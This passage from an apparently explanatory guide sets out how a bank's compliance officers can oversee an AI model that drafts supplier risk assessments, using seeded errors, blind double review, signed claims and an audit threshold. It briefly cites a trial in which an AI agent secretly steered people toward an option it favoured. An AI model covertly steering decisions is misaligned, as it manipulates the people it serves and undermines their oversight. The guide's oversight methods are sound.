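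The bank also has to remove every seeded error. One person outside the review team can keep a register of them, and the software can block final approval of any draft listed there. The bank should alter only the AI's draft, never the supplier's documents, and restore the correct version as soon as the officer has finished. Otherwise, if the officer misses the error, the bank could send customer data to an unsafe company. The bank should also use the register to exclude the false drafts from its statistics and any examples it later gives the assistant.

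A high catch rate shows only that officers notice problems, and they might still sign. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people, 86% of the time, chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring, so a test should count what officers finally decide as well as what they spot. A bank could also have a manager answer some objections raised in the test with a confident reply that contains no new evidence, then count how many objections the officers maintain. Staff would need to know that such tests happen. Nobody seems to have tried this in a compliance team.

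### Reviewing the same file twice

Seeded errors are artificial, so a bank also needs to check for real ones. In blind double review, a second person rates a sample of files without seeing the AI's draft or the first officer's rating. This takes a lot of staff time because it repeats the whole review, but sampling one file in twenty may be enough to show what the usual process misses.

Two blind reviews can also give a rough estimate of how many problems both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 real problems in a set of files and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second reviewer found 60% of the first one's problems, so 15 is probably about 60% of the total, which puts the total at about 25. Together they found 23, so about two remain. If both reviewers tend to miss the same problems, the number remaining is higher. Sharing an AI assistant can make them do so, which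 is another reason to keep it out of this exercise.

Disagreement doesn't show who is right. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors from a hospital experiment. Their agreement was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If compliance officers disagree this much, the bank needs a third person to settle differences, and probably clearer definitions of "medium" and "high", before it blames anyone for a miss.

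An oversight function can use the same sample to judge whether the assistant is worth having. Lijo recommends blind checks of work finished with and without AI, comparing the time saved with the extra errors. If the assistant saves 18 minutes per file but lets through three more errors per hundred files, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to put right. An error involving a supplier that loses customer data would take far longer.

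### The supplier review from Monday to Friday

On Monday the compliance officer reads the certificate, the subcontractor list and the contract's data clauses without opening the draft. Together, the three documents show that the certificate does not cover the subcontractor's site abroad. The officer writes: "High. No security evidence for the site that holds the data. Fairly sure."

The assistant has produced its draft without seeing that note. On Tuesday the officer opens the draft, which rates the risk "medium" and recommends approval. The officer asks for every document that mentions the security of the foreign site, with page numbers, instead of asking whether "high" is too harsh. The assistant finds no certificate and only one relevant sentence, in the questionnaire, where the supplier says its partners "follow equivalent standards". The officer checks that page, then asks for any other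 facts that count against approval. The assistant points to a clause that lets the supplier change subcontractors without telling the bank.

The officer then checks the important claims one by one and signs those that are true. The officer signs the claim that the supplier holds a valid certificate, but not the claim that the certificate covers the place where the data will be held, because it doesn't. The software won't release the assessment as "medium" while that line is unsigned. The officer writes the objection in their own words, "We should not sign until the subcontractor holds a certificate." The assistant may correct the spelling but may not change "should not sign".

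On Thursday the head of payments brings up the three other banks and the cost of delay. Both points may be true, but neither is evidence about the foreign site, so the rating stays at "high". If the supplier sends the subcontractor's certificate on Friday morning, that is new evidence. The officer checks its address, scope and expiry date, changes the rating to "medium" and notes the page.

If no certificate arrives, the officer can refuse, or approve on condition that no customer data goes to the subcontractor until the certificate arrives. An executive with the authority to overrule the officer may still do so, but has to sign a reason that appears next to the objection in the final assessment. Months later, internal audit may sample this file. The auditor reads the certificate before the summary, preferably with a different model, and can see who objected and what happened next.

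The bank runs its other checks on only some files. It plants errors in some drafts, gives a few files to a second reviewer, and checks a sample of suppliers that the assistant rated "low" and no officer examined closely.

### What to drop when time is short

Suppose the full review takes two hours and the officer has only 40 minutes. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Full review | Short review |
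|---|---|---|
| Read the documents that could change the rating | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Record a rating, a reason and a level of confidence | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Open the draft and compare it with the note | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Ask the assistant for evidence and check the pages | 20 minutes | Drop |
| Ask for facts against approval | 15 minutes | Drop first |
| Sign the important claims | 15 minutes | 5 minutes, for the claims that decide the rating |
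| Record the objection, the answer and the decision | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The request for objections is the first step to drop, because the evidence for it is weak and every new point takes time to check. Dropping the assistant's search for evidence is a greater loss, but in this case an officer who has read the certificate and the subcontractor list has already found the main problem. Dropping the written rating would save only two minutes and remove the only proof that the officer had a view before seeing the draft.

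If there isn't time even to read the certificate, the officer should record that nobody has reviewed it and ask for a delay or a condition. Later readers would take a signature to mean that someone had checked it. Files that don't involve customer data or critical services can routinely have the short review, as long as the bank sends some of them for full review.

When someone suggests that the assistant is now good enough for staff to stop reading the file, Lijo's model gives a way to test this. In the model, checking stops being worthwhile when the AI's error rate falls below κ/(C − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error, C is the time lost if an error gets through and R is the time needed to fix one that is caught. Suppose these are 30 minutes, 200 hours and one hour. The threshold is then about 0.25%, and to be 95% confident that the assistant is below it, the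 bank would need to audit about 1,200 drafts in a row without finding an error. A team that rates 1,000 suppliers a year would have to check every draft for more than a year before it could stop, and would have to start again when the AI model changed.
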